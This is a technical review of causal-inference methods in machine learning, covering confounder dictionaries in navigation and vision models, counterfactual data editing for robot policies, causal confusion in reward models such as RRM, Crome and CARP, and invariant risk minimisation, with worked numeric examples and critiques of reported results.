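Suppose that a log records whether a driver pressed the brake pedal, whether the car slowed and whether it hit someone, but not whether a pedestrian was there. A random electrical fault makes the brakes fail 10% of the time when the driver presses the pedal. It also makes them engage by themselves 10% of the time when the driver does not. The log shows the following:

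| | Share of moments | Collisions if the car slowed | Collisions if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal pressed | 26% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Pedal not pressed | 74% | 0.27% | 1.35% |

Overall, the car hits someone in 9.7% of the moments when the driver brakes and 1.2% of the moments when the driver doesn't. Braking looks dangerous because drivers mostly brake when a pedestrian is there.

The first step is to find the effect of slowing on collisions. Pressing the pedal is evidence of a pedestrian, so average over it with its overall frequency:

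collisions | do(car slows) = 0.26 × 6.9% + 0.74 × 0.27% = 2%

collisions | do(car does not slow) = 0.26 × 34.6% + 0.74 × 1.35% = 10%

The second step is to combine these with the effect of the pedal on slowing:

collisions | do(pedal pressed) = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

collisions | do(pedal not pressed) = 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%

Pressing the pedal therefore makes collisions much less likely. The general formula, in which x′ runs over all values of X, is

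P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′)

In GOAT, M is the set of features that attention selects from the current input. For x′, GOAT uses features from other training examples, sampled from 24 clusters. It then adds an attention-weighted average of each set of features. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) had already used attention this way to answer questions about videos.

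As in the back-door module, GOAT computes the weights on x′ from the current input instead of using the overall frequencies P(x′) that the formula requires. If it used the true frequencies, its additive form would again produce a constant.

The choice of mediator is also a problem. In the driving log, the electrical fault separates the effect of slowing from the effect of pressing the pedal. Without it, the car would slow exactly when the driver pressed the pedal, and half the table would be empty. GOAT computes its mediator from the input, with no independent source of variation like the fault. The selected features also exist only inside GOAT, so they cannot have influenced the recorded routes it learns to imitate.

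### What GOAT's results show

With both modules, GOAT's success rate in the 11 new buildings rose from 75.27% to 77.82%. The back-door module alone gave 76.37%, and the front-door module alone gave 76.50%. Wang and colleagues also tried frequency and attention weights for each dictionary, which allows a more direct test of the causal claim:

| Keyword weights | Room weights | Front-door module | Success rate |
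|---|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | No dictionary | No | 75.27% |
| No dictionary | No dictionary | Yes | 76.50% |
| Frequency | Frequency | Yes | 75.22% |
| Frequency | Attention | Yes | 76.59% |
| Attention | Attention | Yes | 75.95% |
| Attention | Frequency | Yes | 77.82% |

Using frequency weights for both dictionaries lowered the success rate by 1.28 points compared with the front-door module alone. These are the weights in the back-door adjustment formula, so they would be expected to do well if adjustment were the reason for the gain. Using attention for both also lowered the success rate. The four combinations average 76.4%, almost the same as having no back-door module, and only one is clearly better.

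Wang and colleagues suggest that attention suits text because sentences are highly structured and the language model is updated during training. The image model stays fixed, so they expect constant frequency weights to disturb its features less. This is a reasonable account of how the components interact, but it concerns ease of training and does not follow from the causal graph.

CausalVLN, from the same group, shows a similar pattern. Its success rate on the same buildings was 71.65% with no dictionary. Using attention for language and frequencies for vision gave 74.07%, while the other three combinations gave between 71.43% and 72.54%. This agreement makes it less likely that the best combination did best by chance, but it is not an independent replication because the two systems share many components and test buildings.

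Removing the room dictionary from GOAT's back-door module lowered the success rate by 1.81 points, more than removing the keyword dictionary or any of the three parts of the front-door module. But the frequency-weighted room term adds the same vector to every image, which an ordinary bias could do. The drop may be due to a change in how training proceeds, other layers removed with the dictionary, or chance.

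Chance is hard to rule out because the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. The full gain of 2.55 points amounts to about 60 of the 2,349 instructions. The standard error of a single success rate over that many instructions is about 0.9 points, before accounting for variation between training runs or correlation between instructions in the same building.

The test buildings also influenced training. GOAT updated its dictionaries every 3,000 steps and whenever the success rate in those buildings reached a new high. This somewhat inflates the scores there, but does not by itself favour one module over another.

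GOAT had the best score on a separate test set of 18 buildings, which is cleaner evidence that it was a good navigator for its time. It succeeded on 74.57% of instructions, compared with 73% for BEVBert, one of the best earlier systems. But Wang and colleagues do not report results on that test set without the causal modules. On the 11 buildings where they do report such results, GOAT without either module already matched BEVBert's 75%, which means much of its performance came from something other than those modules.

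### Is "kitchen" a confounder?

Even a correct calculation gives the wrong answer if the dictionary contains the wrong variables. In the driving log, suppose that an analyst mistakes slowing for a confounder and averages over it with its overall frequency of 30.8%:

pedal pressed: 0.308 × 6.9% + 0.692 × 34.6% = 26%

pedal not pressed: 0.308 × 0.27% + 0.692 × 1.35% = 1%

Adjusting for the car's slowing gives an estimate further from the truth than making no adjustment. The brake pedal prevents collisions by slowing the car, so holding the slowing fixed removes the pedal's benefit from the estimate. The remaining association between braking and collisions arises because drivers press the pedal when a pedestrian is there.

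*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar mistake in image classification and calls it improper causal intervention. One way to stop a classifier from relying on backgrounds is to divide the training images by context, such as sky, ground and water, and keep only features that work in every group. But birds in the sky have their wings spread, so the groups differ in how the wings look as well as in background. The classifier then learns to ignore wings, even though they help identify birds.

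In symbols, let s be the context and m the useful feature, such as a wing. The correct formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_s Σ_m P(y | x, s, m) · P(m | x) · P(s)

If the groups mix context with object features such as wings, P(m | x, s) replaces P(m | x), and the adjustment removes some of the useful signal as well as the background. Finer groups would help, but some combinations of object and context hardly exist, such as fish in the sky. Wang and colleagues therefore train a network to find the groups itself, using one attention map for the object and a complementary one for its context.

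A more basic problem with GOAT's keyword dictionary is that it treats words such as "kitchen" as common causes of the instruction and the action. These words are part of the instruction, and among the parts the agent most needs to follow. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) compares formal definitions that apply to variables that come before the exposure, which here is the instruction. Setting the instruction also sets its words, so there is no separate value of "kitchen" to average over.

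The route is a better candidate for the confounder. In R2R, people wrote instructions to describe existing routes, so the route determined both the instruction and the correct actions. This makes it a confounder in the strict sense, like the pedestrian in the brake lamp example, and it is what the agent should infer from its input.

Room types are more plausible confounders, since the kind of room affects both what the camera sees and where people usually go next. But an agent on its way to the kitchen has to recognise a kitchen, and fully removing room information from the image would make this impossible. GOAT avoids this problem because it adds the dictionary average to the original features and removes nothing.

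Both navigation papers offer a calculation as evidence that they chose the right variables. GOAT counts how often words occur together in the training instructions and finds that P(y | do(x)) differs from P(y | x). For the word "table", for instance, the adjusted probabilities of "past", "left" and "right" are more even. However, the two formulas usually differ whenever z is related to both x and y, even if z is not a confounder. Adjusting for slowing in the driving log also changes the numbers, although slowing is a mediator.

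For CausalVLN, Wang and colleagues did the same with objects in images. Adjustment lowered the probability of seeing a door given a photo from 80% to 62%, which they consider closer to common sense. It also lowered some probabilities of 100%, which points to an error. If every image with one object also contains a door, this remains true whatever else is in the image, so every conditional probability that the data can supply for the sum equals 1. Since the weights add up to 1, the total can be lower only if some objects never appear with the first one and the calculation counts those missing cases as zero. *Some considerations on the back door theorem and conditional randomization* (2013) lists positivity among the conditions for the formula, and that condition fails here.

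### The case for dictionaries

VC R-CNN provides the strongest evidence that dictionaries are useful, because it was compared with a version that learns from the same images and predicts the same neighbouring objects without a dictionary. The dictionary version did better in captioning, question answering and visual reasoning, with two different base models for each task. Its captions also mentioned fewer objects that were not in the picture. It is easy to use, since other systems only have to append its features to their own.

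Wang and colleagues also tested what the dictionary contained and how the network weighted it. The table shows a captioning score and the accuracy on questions about images, using the stronger base model for each task:

| Version | Captioning | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | 128.6 | 67.4% |
| Random dictionary | 127.5 | 66.9% |
| Class averages, frequency weights only | 128.9 | 67.2% |
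| Class averages, frequency and attention weights | 131.6 | 67.7% |

The random dictionary did slightly worse than no dictionary, so the gain does not come from just adding a table of vectors, and the entries do carry useful information about objects. Weighting the entries by frequency alone worked about as well as having no dictionary, as the algebra would suggest. The benefit appeared when attention could choose among the entries, which suggests that the network uses the dictionary as a memory of what typical objects look like. Such a memory could help without removing any confounding.

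Wang and colleagues also worried that some entries might be colliders and used a separate causal test to filter out affected training examples. Filtering raised the captioning score from 131.5 to 131.6 and left question-answering accuracy unchanged. They note that the test may be unreliable on real images.

A similar control for CausalVLN gave a less favourable result. On success weighted by path length, which also rewards short routes, CausalVLN scored 61.67 with no dictionary, 63.14 with a randomly initialised one, 63.42 with class averages computed in advance and 64.34 with averages updated during training. A randomly initialised dictionary was therefore enough for more than half of the total gain.

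CausalVLN also narrowed the gap in success rates between familiar and new buildings, from 8 points with its designers' previous agent to 5, which they interpret as better generalisation. Two points of the three-point drop came from a lower success rate in familiar buildings, which fell from 81% to 79%, and one from a higher rate in new buildings, which rose from 73% to 74%. With extra synthetic instructions, the success rate improved in both types of building.

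Some researchers defend attention itself as a form of back-door adjustment. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) argues that learned vectors can represent the states of the confounder and that an attention-weighted sum can replace the sum over z. The method then keeps the main directions in the attention map as causal signals and suppresses the rest. But the observational formula also sums over z, and differs from the adjustment formula only in its weights. The main directions also need not be causal, since a shortcut that works for almost every training image could be one of the strongest patterns in the map.

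### Larger models

*Causal-LLaVA* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to multimodal language models. It modified LLaVA to reduce object hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image. For example, LLaVA might mention chairs when the image shows only a table. Hu, Wang and colleagues found that after LLaVA converts image features into a form its language model can process, the representation of "dining table" lies close to those of the ten objects that most often appear with it.

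Causal-LLaVA adds object dictionaries at this conversion step and in the last layer of the language model. Afterwards, the representations of the table and the objects that usually appear with it are further apart. Hu and colleagues compute the weights from the current input and explain that this stops the average from collapsing to a static vector. They see this as giving the model more capacity, but their additive formula requires the static vector.

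The share of captions that mention a nonexistent object fell from 33.0% to 30.9% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.3% to 28.2% in a 13-billion-parameter one. For the newer LLaVA-1.5, it fell only from 52.1% to 51.4%. The larger drops in the older models may come partly from the training settings, because Hu and colleagues also doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate in the first training stage when they added the dictionaries. They kept the standard settings for LLaVA-1.5, which makes that comparison fairer.

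Their other tests show that both dictionaries contribute and that the results depend heavily on how the attention layer is built. In an early training stage, two versions with a different choice of learned matrices mentioned about 17% of the objects in the images, compared with about 50% for the original model. None of the tests uses a random dictionary or an ordinary attention layer of the same size, so they cannot separate the effect of the object averages from that of the extra parameters.

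The definition of a confounder has also become looser. *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) fills its dictionary with randomly chosen correct answers from the training set and applies NWGM. Because these entries are all text, the model might stop using the image, so the method adds mismatched examples and a penalty to encourage it to use the visual content.

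## Can training on edited examples break the correlation?

A confounder dictionary leaves the spurious correlation in the recorded data. Another approach is to remove the correlation from the data using counterfactual examples. Researchers make each one by changing one factor of a real example and holding the rest fixed.

Suppose a robot arm has to follow a written instruction to put a block in the left or right tray. In 100 demonstrations the block is green and goes right, and in another 100 it is purple and goes left, because whoever set up the scenes used one block for each task. Colour then predicts the movement perfectly, and it may be an easier cue for a network to learn than the instruction.

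Now take a green-right demonstration and recolour the block purple, keeping the instruction and the movement. This imitates do(colour = purple), because whoever set up the scene no longer determines the colour, while the instruction, which is the real cause of the movement, stays the same. The result should match what the camera would have recorded if someone had repainted the block beforehand. Recolouring purple-left demonstrations gives green-left examples in the same way. These crossed examples weaken the correlation:

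| Crossed examples of each kind | Green blocks that go right | Green blocks that go left | Share of green blocks that go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 0.33 |

Adding 50 crossed examples of each kind lowers P(right | green) from 1 to 100/150, or 0.67. Adding 100 lowers it to 0.5, which equals P(right | do(green)), so colour carries no information about the movement. Adding 200 would make colour a cue for the opposite tray. The shortcut fails often well before the correlation disappears. With 50 crossed examples of each kind, it is already wrong a third of the time, while the instruction gives the correct tray in every example.

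Editing creates the missing combinations, so it works even where positivity fails, as in the first row. But the designer has to assume that colour does not matter, whereas a trial with a real purple block would test that assumption.

The edit must therefore change only what it is meant to change, and the label must still be right afterwards. Software that recolours the block but also smudges the tray fails the first condition. If purple blocks were heavier and needed a firmer grip, the movement recorded with a green block would be the wrong label once the block was recoloured purple. If an edit changes a real cause, for example by replacing "right" with "left" in the instruction, the old movement is wrong and someone has to produce a new one.

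### Robot datasets that come in pieces

Large robot datasets can have the same problem as the two blocks. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) pools more than a million episodes from many collections, each with its own robots, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the dataset.

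Xing and colleagues measured how varied each sub-dataset is and how far apart the sub-datasets are. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a vector. If d is the distance between two vectors from the same sub-dataset, then

diversity = 1 / (average of exp(−t · d²))

If all images are identical, d is always zero and diversity is 1, its lowest possible value. A larger t means only very similar images count as alike. Disparity uses the same formula, but with pairs of images from different sub-datasets.

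Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets and found all of them much less diverse than common image datasets. DROID, whose collectors had aimed for variety, was still several orders of magnitude less diverse than those image datasets. Plots of the image vectors showed separate clusters with little overlap, which they call fragmentation. Of about 182,000 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

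Their theory explains how such a structure creates correlations even if every laboratory varies its scenes and tasks independently. Take two equally large sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when each determines the other, is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks in each sub-dataset. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is 0 and the result is 1, as with the two blocks. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the result is one third.

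Diversity does not hide which sub-dataset an image comes from. In this example, the viewpoint still supplies one bit of information about the task. That bit used to identify the task, but now it only narrows eight tasks to four, so the policy has to get the rest from the instruction.

According to a second result, the correlation weakens as the sub-datasets share more viewpoints and tasks, and vanishes when they share all of them. This also requires the shared values to be equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose one laboratory uses green blocks 90% of the time and the right tray 90% of the time, independently, while another uses each 10% of the time. Both laboratories use every colour and tray, but in the pooled data 82% of green blocks go in the right tray.

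### When more variety makes things worse

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues built pairs of sub-datasets in LIBERO. The two sub-datasets in a pair differed in both the bowl's starting positions and the range of camera angles. The researchers then tested each policy with the positions from one sub-dataset and the angles from the other. People also watched the runs and scored how far the robot followed the viewpoint instead of the task, from 0 for no shortcut to 1 for a clear one.

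Xing and colleagues tested a policy without language input, a small VLA, and π0, a stronger VLA pretrained on large robot datasets. For all three, widening the range of viewpoints or moving the two ranges closer together raised success on the swapped pairings above zero. The shortcut faded before the policies began to succeed. More bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not the policy without language, which had no instruction to use instead. Because they chose the ranges to capture the point where behaviour changed, the results show the direction of the effect but not its typical size.

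More varied data can also do harm. When the small VLA trained on ten tasks filmed from two viewpoints, it had some success on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint. Success fell to zero when each task had its own viewpoint, which then identified the exact task.

Parts of OXE have this flaw. In one sub-dataset, the scene and the task change together. In another, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and this happened to coincide with changes of task. A third has occasional lighting changes that are unrelated to the task and do no harm. Adding data therefore makes shortcuts worse when each new batch has its own task and its own surroundings.

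On a real arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, filmed by the right one. Both bags were always on the table. They compared two remedies:

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
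| Plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Even with the third object added, the data contained no demonstration of moving the tissue bag filmed from the right, so the viewpoint could still rule out one of the three objects. But the viewpoint no longer determined the task, and this seems to have been enough to make π0 use the instruction. The generated images did supply the missing pairings of the original tasks and viewpoints, yet they helped less. The tests were small, with ten runs per condition, and adding the third object also added new real demonstrations, so the comparison does not show that real data are better in general.

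In a separate experiment, the researchers cut objects out of the images, filled in the background and pasted in other objects. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. They did not report success rates for this experiment because precise cutting and pasting was difficult. The edit also leaves the recorded movement unchanged, even though a grip that suits a banana may not suit a watermelon.

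### New instructions for old images

A different edit keeps the image and changes the instruction. If a robot has only seen a chest of drawers when someone wanted a drawer opened, it can ignore the instruction and still act correctly. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds other instructions that the robot could have followed from the same image, along with movements that would carry them out.

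For a wheeled robot, the method works in four steps:

1. Cut each recorded drive into simple pieces, such as "turn left" and "go forward", according to how sharply the robot turned.
2. At the start of each piece, show the image to a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and ask for a different instruction that would have been possible there, with the simple command that fits it.
3. Have a small policy, trained on the real drives, turn that command into eight steps of movement.
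4. Train a VLA on the original and the new examples together.

The small policy makes the third step feasible. It only has to follow commands such as "turn left". These correspond closely to movements regardless of what the image shows, so the policy is unlikely to learn to ignore them.

Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how much the instruction says about the action once the image is known:

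I(action; instruction | image) ≥ H(command | image) − H(command | instruction, image)

If a hallway image is always paired with "go forward", both terms on the right are zero, and a policy may be able to ignore the instruction. If the same image is paired with four equally common commands and the instruction always determines which one applies, the bound is two bits. The bound describes the data, and Glossop and colleagues reasonably assume that a policy trained on such data will rely more on instructions.

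Eleven people checked a sample of the new counterfactual labels and judged about 70% correct. The most common fault was in how the movement related to the scene, including movements that would probably have ended in a collision. The block example suggests why such data can still help. If 30 of every 100 crossed examples have the wrong movement, P(right | green) is 0.65 instead of 0.5, and the instruction matches 85% of all the movements, while colour matches only 65%.

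In the real-world tests, the robot had five attempts at each of 27 instructions. The control was the same VLA trained without the counterfactual examples. A second comparison had a vision-language model choose the simple commands during the drive, with no further training. The per-task results add up as follows:

| Type of instruction | With counterfactual examples | Without | Commands chosen during the drive |
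|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Follow a wall or other feature | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
| Move relative to an object | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| Total | 68 of 135 | 23 of 135 | 26 of 135 |

This is a gain of 33 percentage points, although Glossop and colleagues report 27. The last column suggests that the benefit comes from training on the new examples, since access to a vision-language model's knowledge was not enough. The gain is uneven. When told to pass to the left or right of a pillar, the control succeeded in all ten attempts and the counterfactual version in two. The control's success here is hard to reconcile with the view that it mostly ignored language.

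The manipulation results are a more direct test because they compare scenes where the task can be inferred from the image with scenes where it can't. Glossop and colleagues added 500,000 counterfactual instructions and movements to Bridge, a dataset of about 60,000 robot-arm demonstrations. With only the relevant objects on the table, the two versions did about equally well, at 35 and 32 successes in 60. With other objects present, the control fell to 19, while the counterfactual version's results for the six tasks add up to 32, although the stated total is 35. Most of the gap between 19 and 32 came from putting a mushroom in a pot, where the counterfactual version succeeded 8 times and the control never did. The control did better at putting the mushroom on a plate, with 8 successes to 4.

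CAST creates no new images, so the policy never learns what the robot would see after it starts following a new instruction. When a person walked in front of the robot, its success rate fell from 63% to about 40%, often because it avoided the person and then did not return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the missing images or slow computation may be responsible.

### Swapping parts that do not interact

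Editing examples doesn't require new images if the data list each object's position and speed. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, which builds new examples entirely from pieces of recorded ones. If two billiard balls are far apart, neither affects how the other moves in the next instant, so CoDA can combine one ball's movement from one recording with the other ball's movement from another.

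The swap is valid only if the parts do not interact in either recording or in the new combination. CoDA checks this by estimating which objects influence which at each moment, and it discards invalid combinations, such as one in which the two balls would now collide. With n recordings and m independent parts, there are up to n^m combinations, so 1,000 recordings of two balls give up to a million, although each ball still has only 1,000 recorded movements.

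A subtler condition is that the same physical rules must apply in both recordings. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of them icy. Because the floor is constant within each room, it seems not to affect how things move. But an edit that moves a sliding object from the icy room to the dry one would produce an example that could never happen.

With 25,000 recorded steps from a version of Pong, adding an equal number of CoDA steps raised the success rate from 13% to 44%, while adding data from a learned simulator raised it only to 19%. With 250,000 recorded steps, the best mixture gave 88%, compared with 78% for the real data alone. Overall, CoDA helped about as much as doubling the real data.

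These experiments measured how quickly an agent learned but did not change the test conditions to see whether it had relied on a shortcut. Recombination should weaken accidental correlations between objects, but it also overrepresents moments when no objects are touching. CoDA is also a method for reinforcement learning, where an example only has to show an action's result correctly. In behavioural cloning, the action has to be the one the expert would choose, and an expert might act differently if the second ball were somewhere else.

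### When the reward itself is confused

Edited examples have had their widest use outside robotics, in training reward models. A reward model scores the outputs that a language model produces, and developers train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. The scores come from comparisons. People say which of two answers, A or B, they prefer, and training fits a function r so that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

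This is called the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, r may come to measure length.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure in simulated robots, where the true reward was known. They generated 52,326 comparisons from the true reward, fitted a small network to them, and trained a policy to maximise the network's score.

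| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the policies' behaviour higher than that of the successful policy, so they had not simply failed to find behaviour that the network scored highly. The reaching arm, for instance, folded up and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the comparisons, and spinning pushed the speed far beyond anything in that data.

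In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance along that direction, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one at the mouth. Distance does cause the reward, but the network learned the wrong function of it. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching task but did not help here. An edited example with the spoon behind the head, labelled as worse, would address the mistake directly, but someone would have to think of including that example.

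Held-out accuracy was again a poor predictor of policy performance. With two kinds of noise in the preferences, accuracy stayed the same or rose, while the resulting policies became far worse. Hiding the food particles from the reward network cut success in feeding from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing them. A later paper, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), calls such failures reward confusion and treats them as causal confusion that arises while learning a reward.

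### Shuffled answers

Language models have many possible shortcuts, including length, bold type, bullet points and stock phrases. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) avoid having to list them. They divide the influences on a preference into quality, which depends on the prompt, and artifacts, which depend only on the two answers. They then pair the same answers with different prompts.

For each prompt, the method borrows the answers to two other prompts, which gives six answers and 15 possible pairs. Three rules supply the labels:

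- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original preference stands. This covers one pair.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins. This covers eight pairs.
- If neither belongs, the result is a tie. This covers six pairs.

Suppose the longer answer won 80% of the original comparisons. In the eight mixed pairs, length is unrelated to which answer belongs to the prompt, so the longer one wins about half the time. A rule that picks the longer answer is then right in (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or about 53%, of the pairs that have a winner, and it gets all six ties wrong.

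Liu and colleagues conclude that artifacts no longer influence the preference in the augmented data, but this does not rule out every shortcut. Suppose a reward gives zero to any off-topic answer, and 10 plus a bonus for length to any on-topic answer. This reward fits the 14 added pairs almost perfectly, yet it still scores the longer of two relevant answers higher, which is the mistake the method was supposed to remove. The added pairs train the model to check relevance but contain no evidence about which of two relevant answers is better.

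The method raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to train a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. Using the new reward model instead of the old one raised the language model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.27 to 8.31. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with a reference model's, the win rate rose from 33% to 52% after correcting for length, which suggests that the language model did not gain merely by writing more.

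### Answers made better or worse on purpose

A reward model needs examples that differ in quality to learn which of two relevant answers is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes a method, Crome, that produces them. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The direction of the edit determines the label, so the original answer is labeled better than a degraded version and worse than an improved one.

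Editing an answer for clarity can also make it longer. Crome therefore places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. The training loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, which discourages a general preference for length. However, a reward that combines relevance with length would also score the two answers equally. Crome also drops generated pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly with confidence.

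A model built on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly scored 81.2% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of Crome's gain over RRM came from safety (12 points) and reasoning (7 points). Crome had the best average in all six combinations of base model and training method, but RRM did better on ordinary chat in five of them and on difficult chat in three.

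Srivastava and colleagues also tested comparisons that they had altered without changing the meaning, for instance by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, none of which it had trained on. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the unaltered comparisons, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%.

Crome's advantage over RRM does not depend on having a leading language model write the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the original edits, and its knowledge could have explained the large gains, but when the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome still scored 85.2% and RRM 82.5%. Gemma was, however, three times the size of the reward model.

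The evidence on policies is more limited for Crome than for RRM. Srivastava and colleagues had a fixed language model write several answers and used the reward model to choose one. When each reward model chose from 32 answers, a judge preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%. Choosing among 32 answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than training a policy against it. That kind of training led Tien and colleagues' robots into situations that the comparisons had never covered.

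### Measuring relevance instead of editing

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) introduces an alternative, CARP, that leaves the comparisons unedited. The researchers collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from each answer. The four answers differ in style but share a prompt, so the decoder should learn to ignore style.

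The decoder's error, s, is low when an answer closely reflects its prompt. CARP adds the difference in s to the training loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

Here σ turns a number into a probability. If ordinary training would give the reward r₀, the best solution under CARP is r = r₀ − k · s. CARP therefore amounts to subtracting a penalty for straying from the prompt, and k sets the strength of that penalty.

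The decoder appears to ignore style. Given a good answer and a version rewritten to be longer or more flattering, it favoured the original 88% of the time. But it favoured answers that people had preferred over those they had rejected only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that s adds information that the human labels lack. It also means that the signal cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one on the same topic, as they acknowledge.

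On RewardBench, CARP raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 83.2% to 86.8% with a 9-billion-parameter model, while RRM reached 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored 75.5% and CARP 74.5%. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to a type of reward model that has no natural way to represent ties, so the comparison may understate RRM's performance. Using CARP to choose among eight answers raised the length-corrected win rate only from 48.3% to 49.9% and did not change the uncorrected rate.

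Treating relevance as quality can fail on safety prompts, because the right response to a harmful request is often a refusal with little detail about what the prompt asked for. CARP turns off its penalty in the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training data, but accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in the larger model. RRM's fell further, to 81.0%, probably because its rules mislabel refusals. A polite refusal written for one dangerous request is also a good response to another, but RRM marks it as a tie or a loss. Srivastava and colleagues found that RRM improved safety results in some models and worsened them in others.

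### Naming the cue and hiding the edit

All of these methods depend on someone deciding what should matter. To recolour a block, the designer must first suspect that the policy relies on colour. Xing and colleagues deliberately varied the viewpoint, but they do not identify which cues policies trained on all of OXE use. Crome does not require anyone to name the unwanted cues, but it relies on a language model to name the wanted ones. If that model treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, its edits will train the reward model to make the same error. RRM and CARP need no list of wanted or unwanted cues, but they use a narrower idea of quality.

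The other difficulty is that editing software leaves traces, such as blurred edges in an image or a typical turn of phrase in a text. In the block example with 100 crossed examples of each kind, only the crossed examples are edited images. A network could fit all 400 examples without using the instruction by following colour in clean images and doing the opposite in images with traces. Real camera images have no such traces, so on the robot the policy would follow colour.

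The camera views that Xing and colleagues generated have this structure, because the original images always show the original pairings. The shortcut score still fell from 0.6 to 0.15, so π0 cannot have relied mainly on such a rule. The researchers nevertheless list generator artifacts as an obstacle to using the method on larger datasets.

One remedy is to make the traces equally common on both sides. For the blocks, this means also running the green-right images through the software and painting the block green again. Crome does something similar, since some of its rewritten answers win and others lose. RATE, a method for measuring how an attribute affects a reward model's scores, rewrites each answer twice so that both texts it compares are rewrites. Lu and colleagues used this idea to test for length bias by lengthening each answer, shortening the result, and comparing the two rewrites.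 The ordinary reward model scored the shorter version higher only 25% of the time, while CARP did so 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected of a model without length bias.

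## Can a training objective make a policy ignore an unwanted cue?

Researchers can penalize a policy for relying on an unwanted cue by adding a term to the training loss, rather than editing the training examples to remove the shortcut. The difficulty is finding a measure of this reliance that can be computed during training.

### Stable predictions across environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) builds on the observation that spurious correlations tend to vary between datasets. Cows might stand on green pasture in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, while the shape of a cow is equally informative in both. Shuffling the two collections together hides this difference. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps them as separate environments and looks for features for which the same predictor works best in each.

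The full version of IRM requires the last layer of the network to be the best possible one for every environment at once. This is a hard nested problem, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes the last layer at w = 1 and minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the network's prediction, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A nonzero slope means that scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, so the penalty rises.

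The main test used Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label depends on whether the digit is below five, but Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour predicts it correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% at test.

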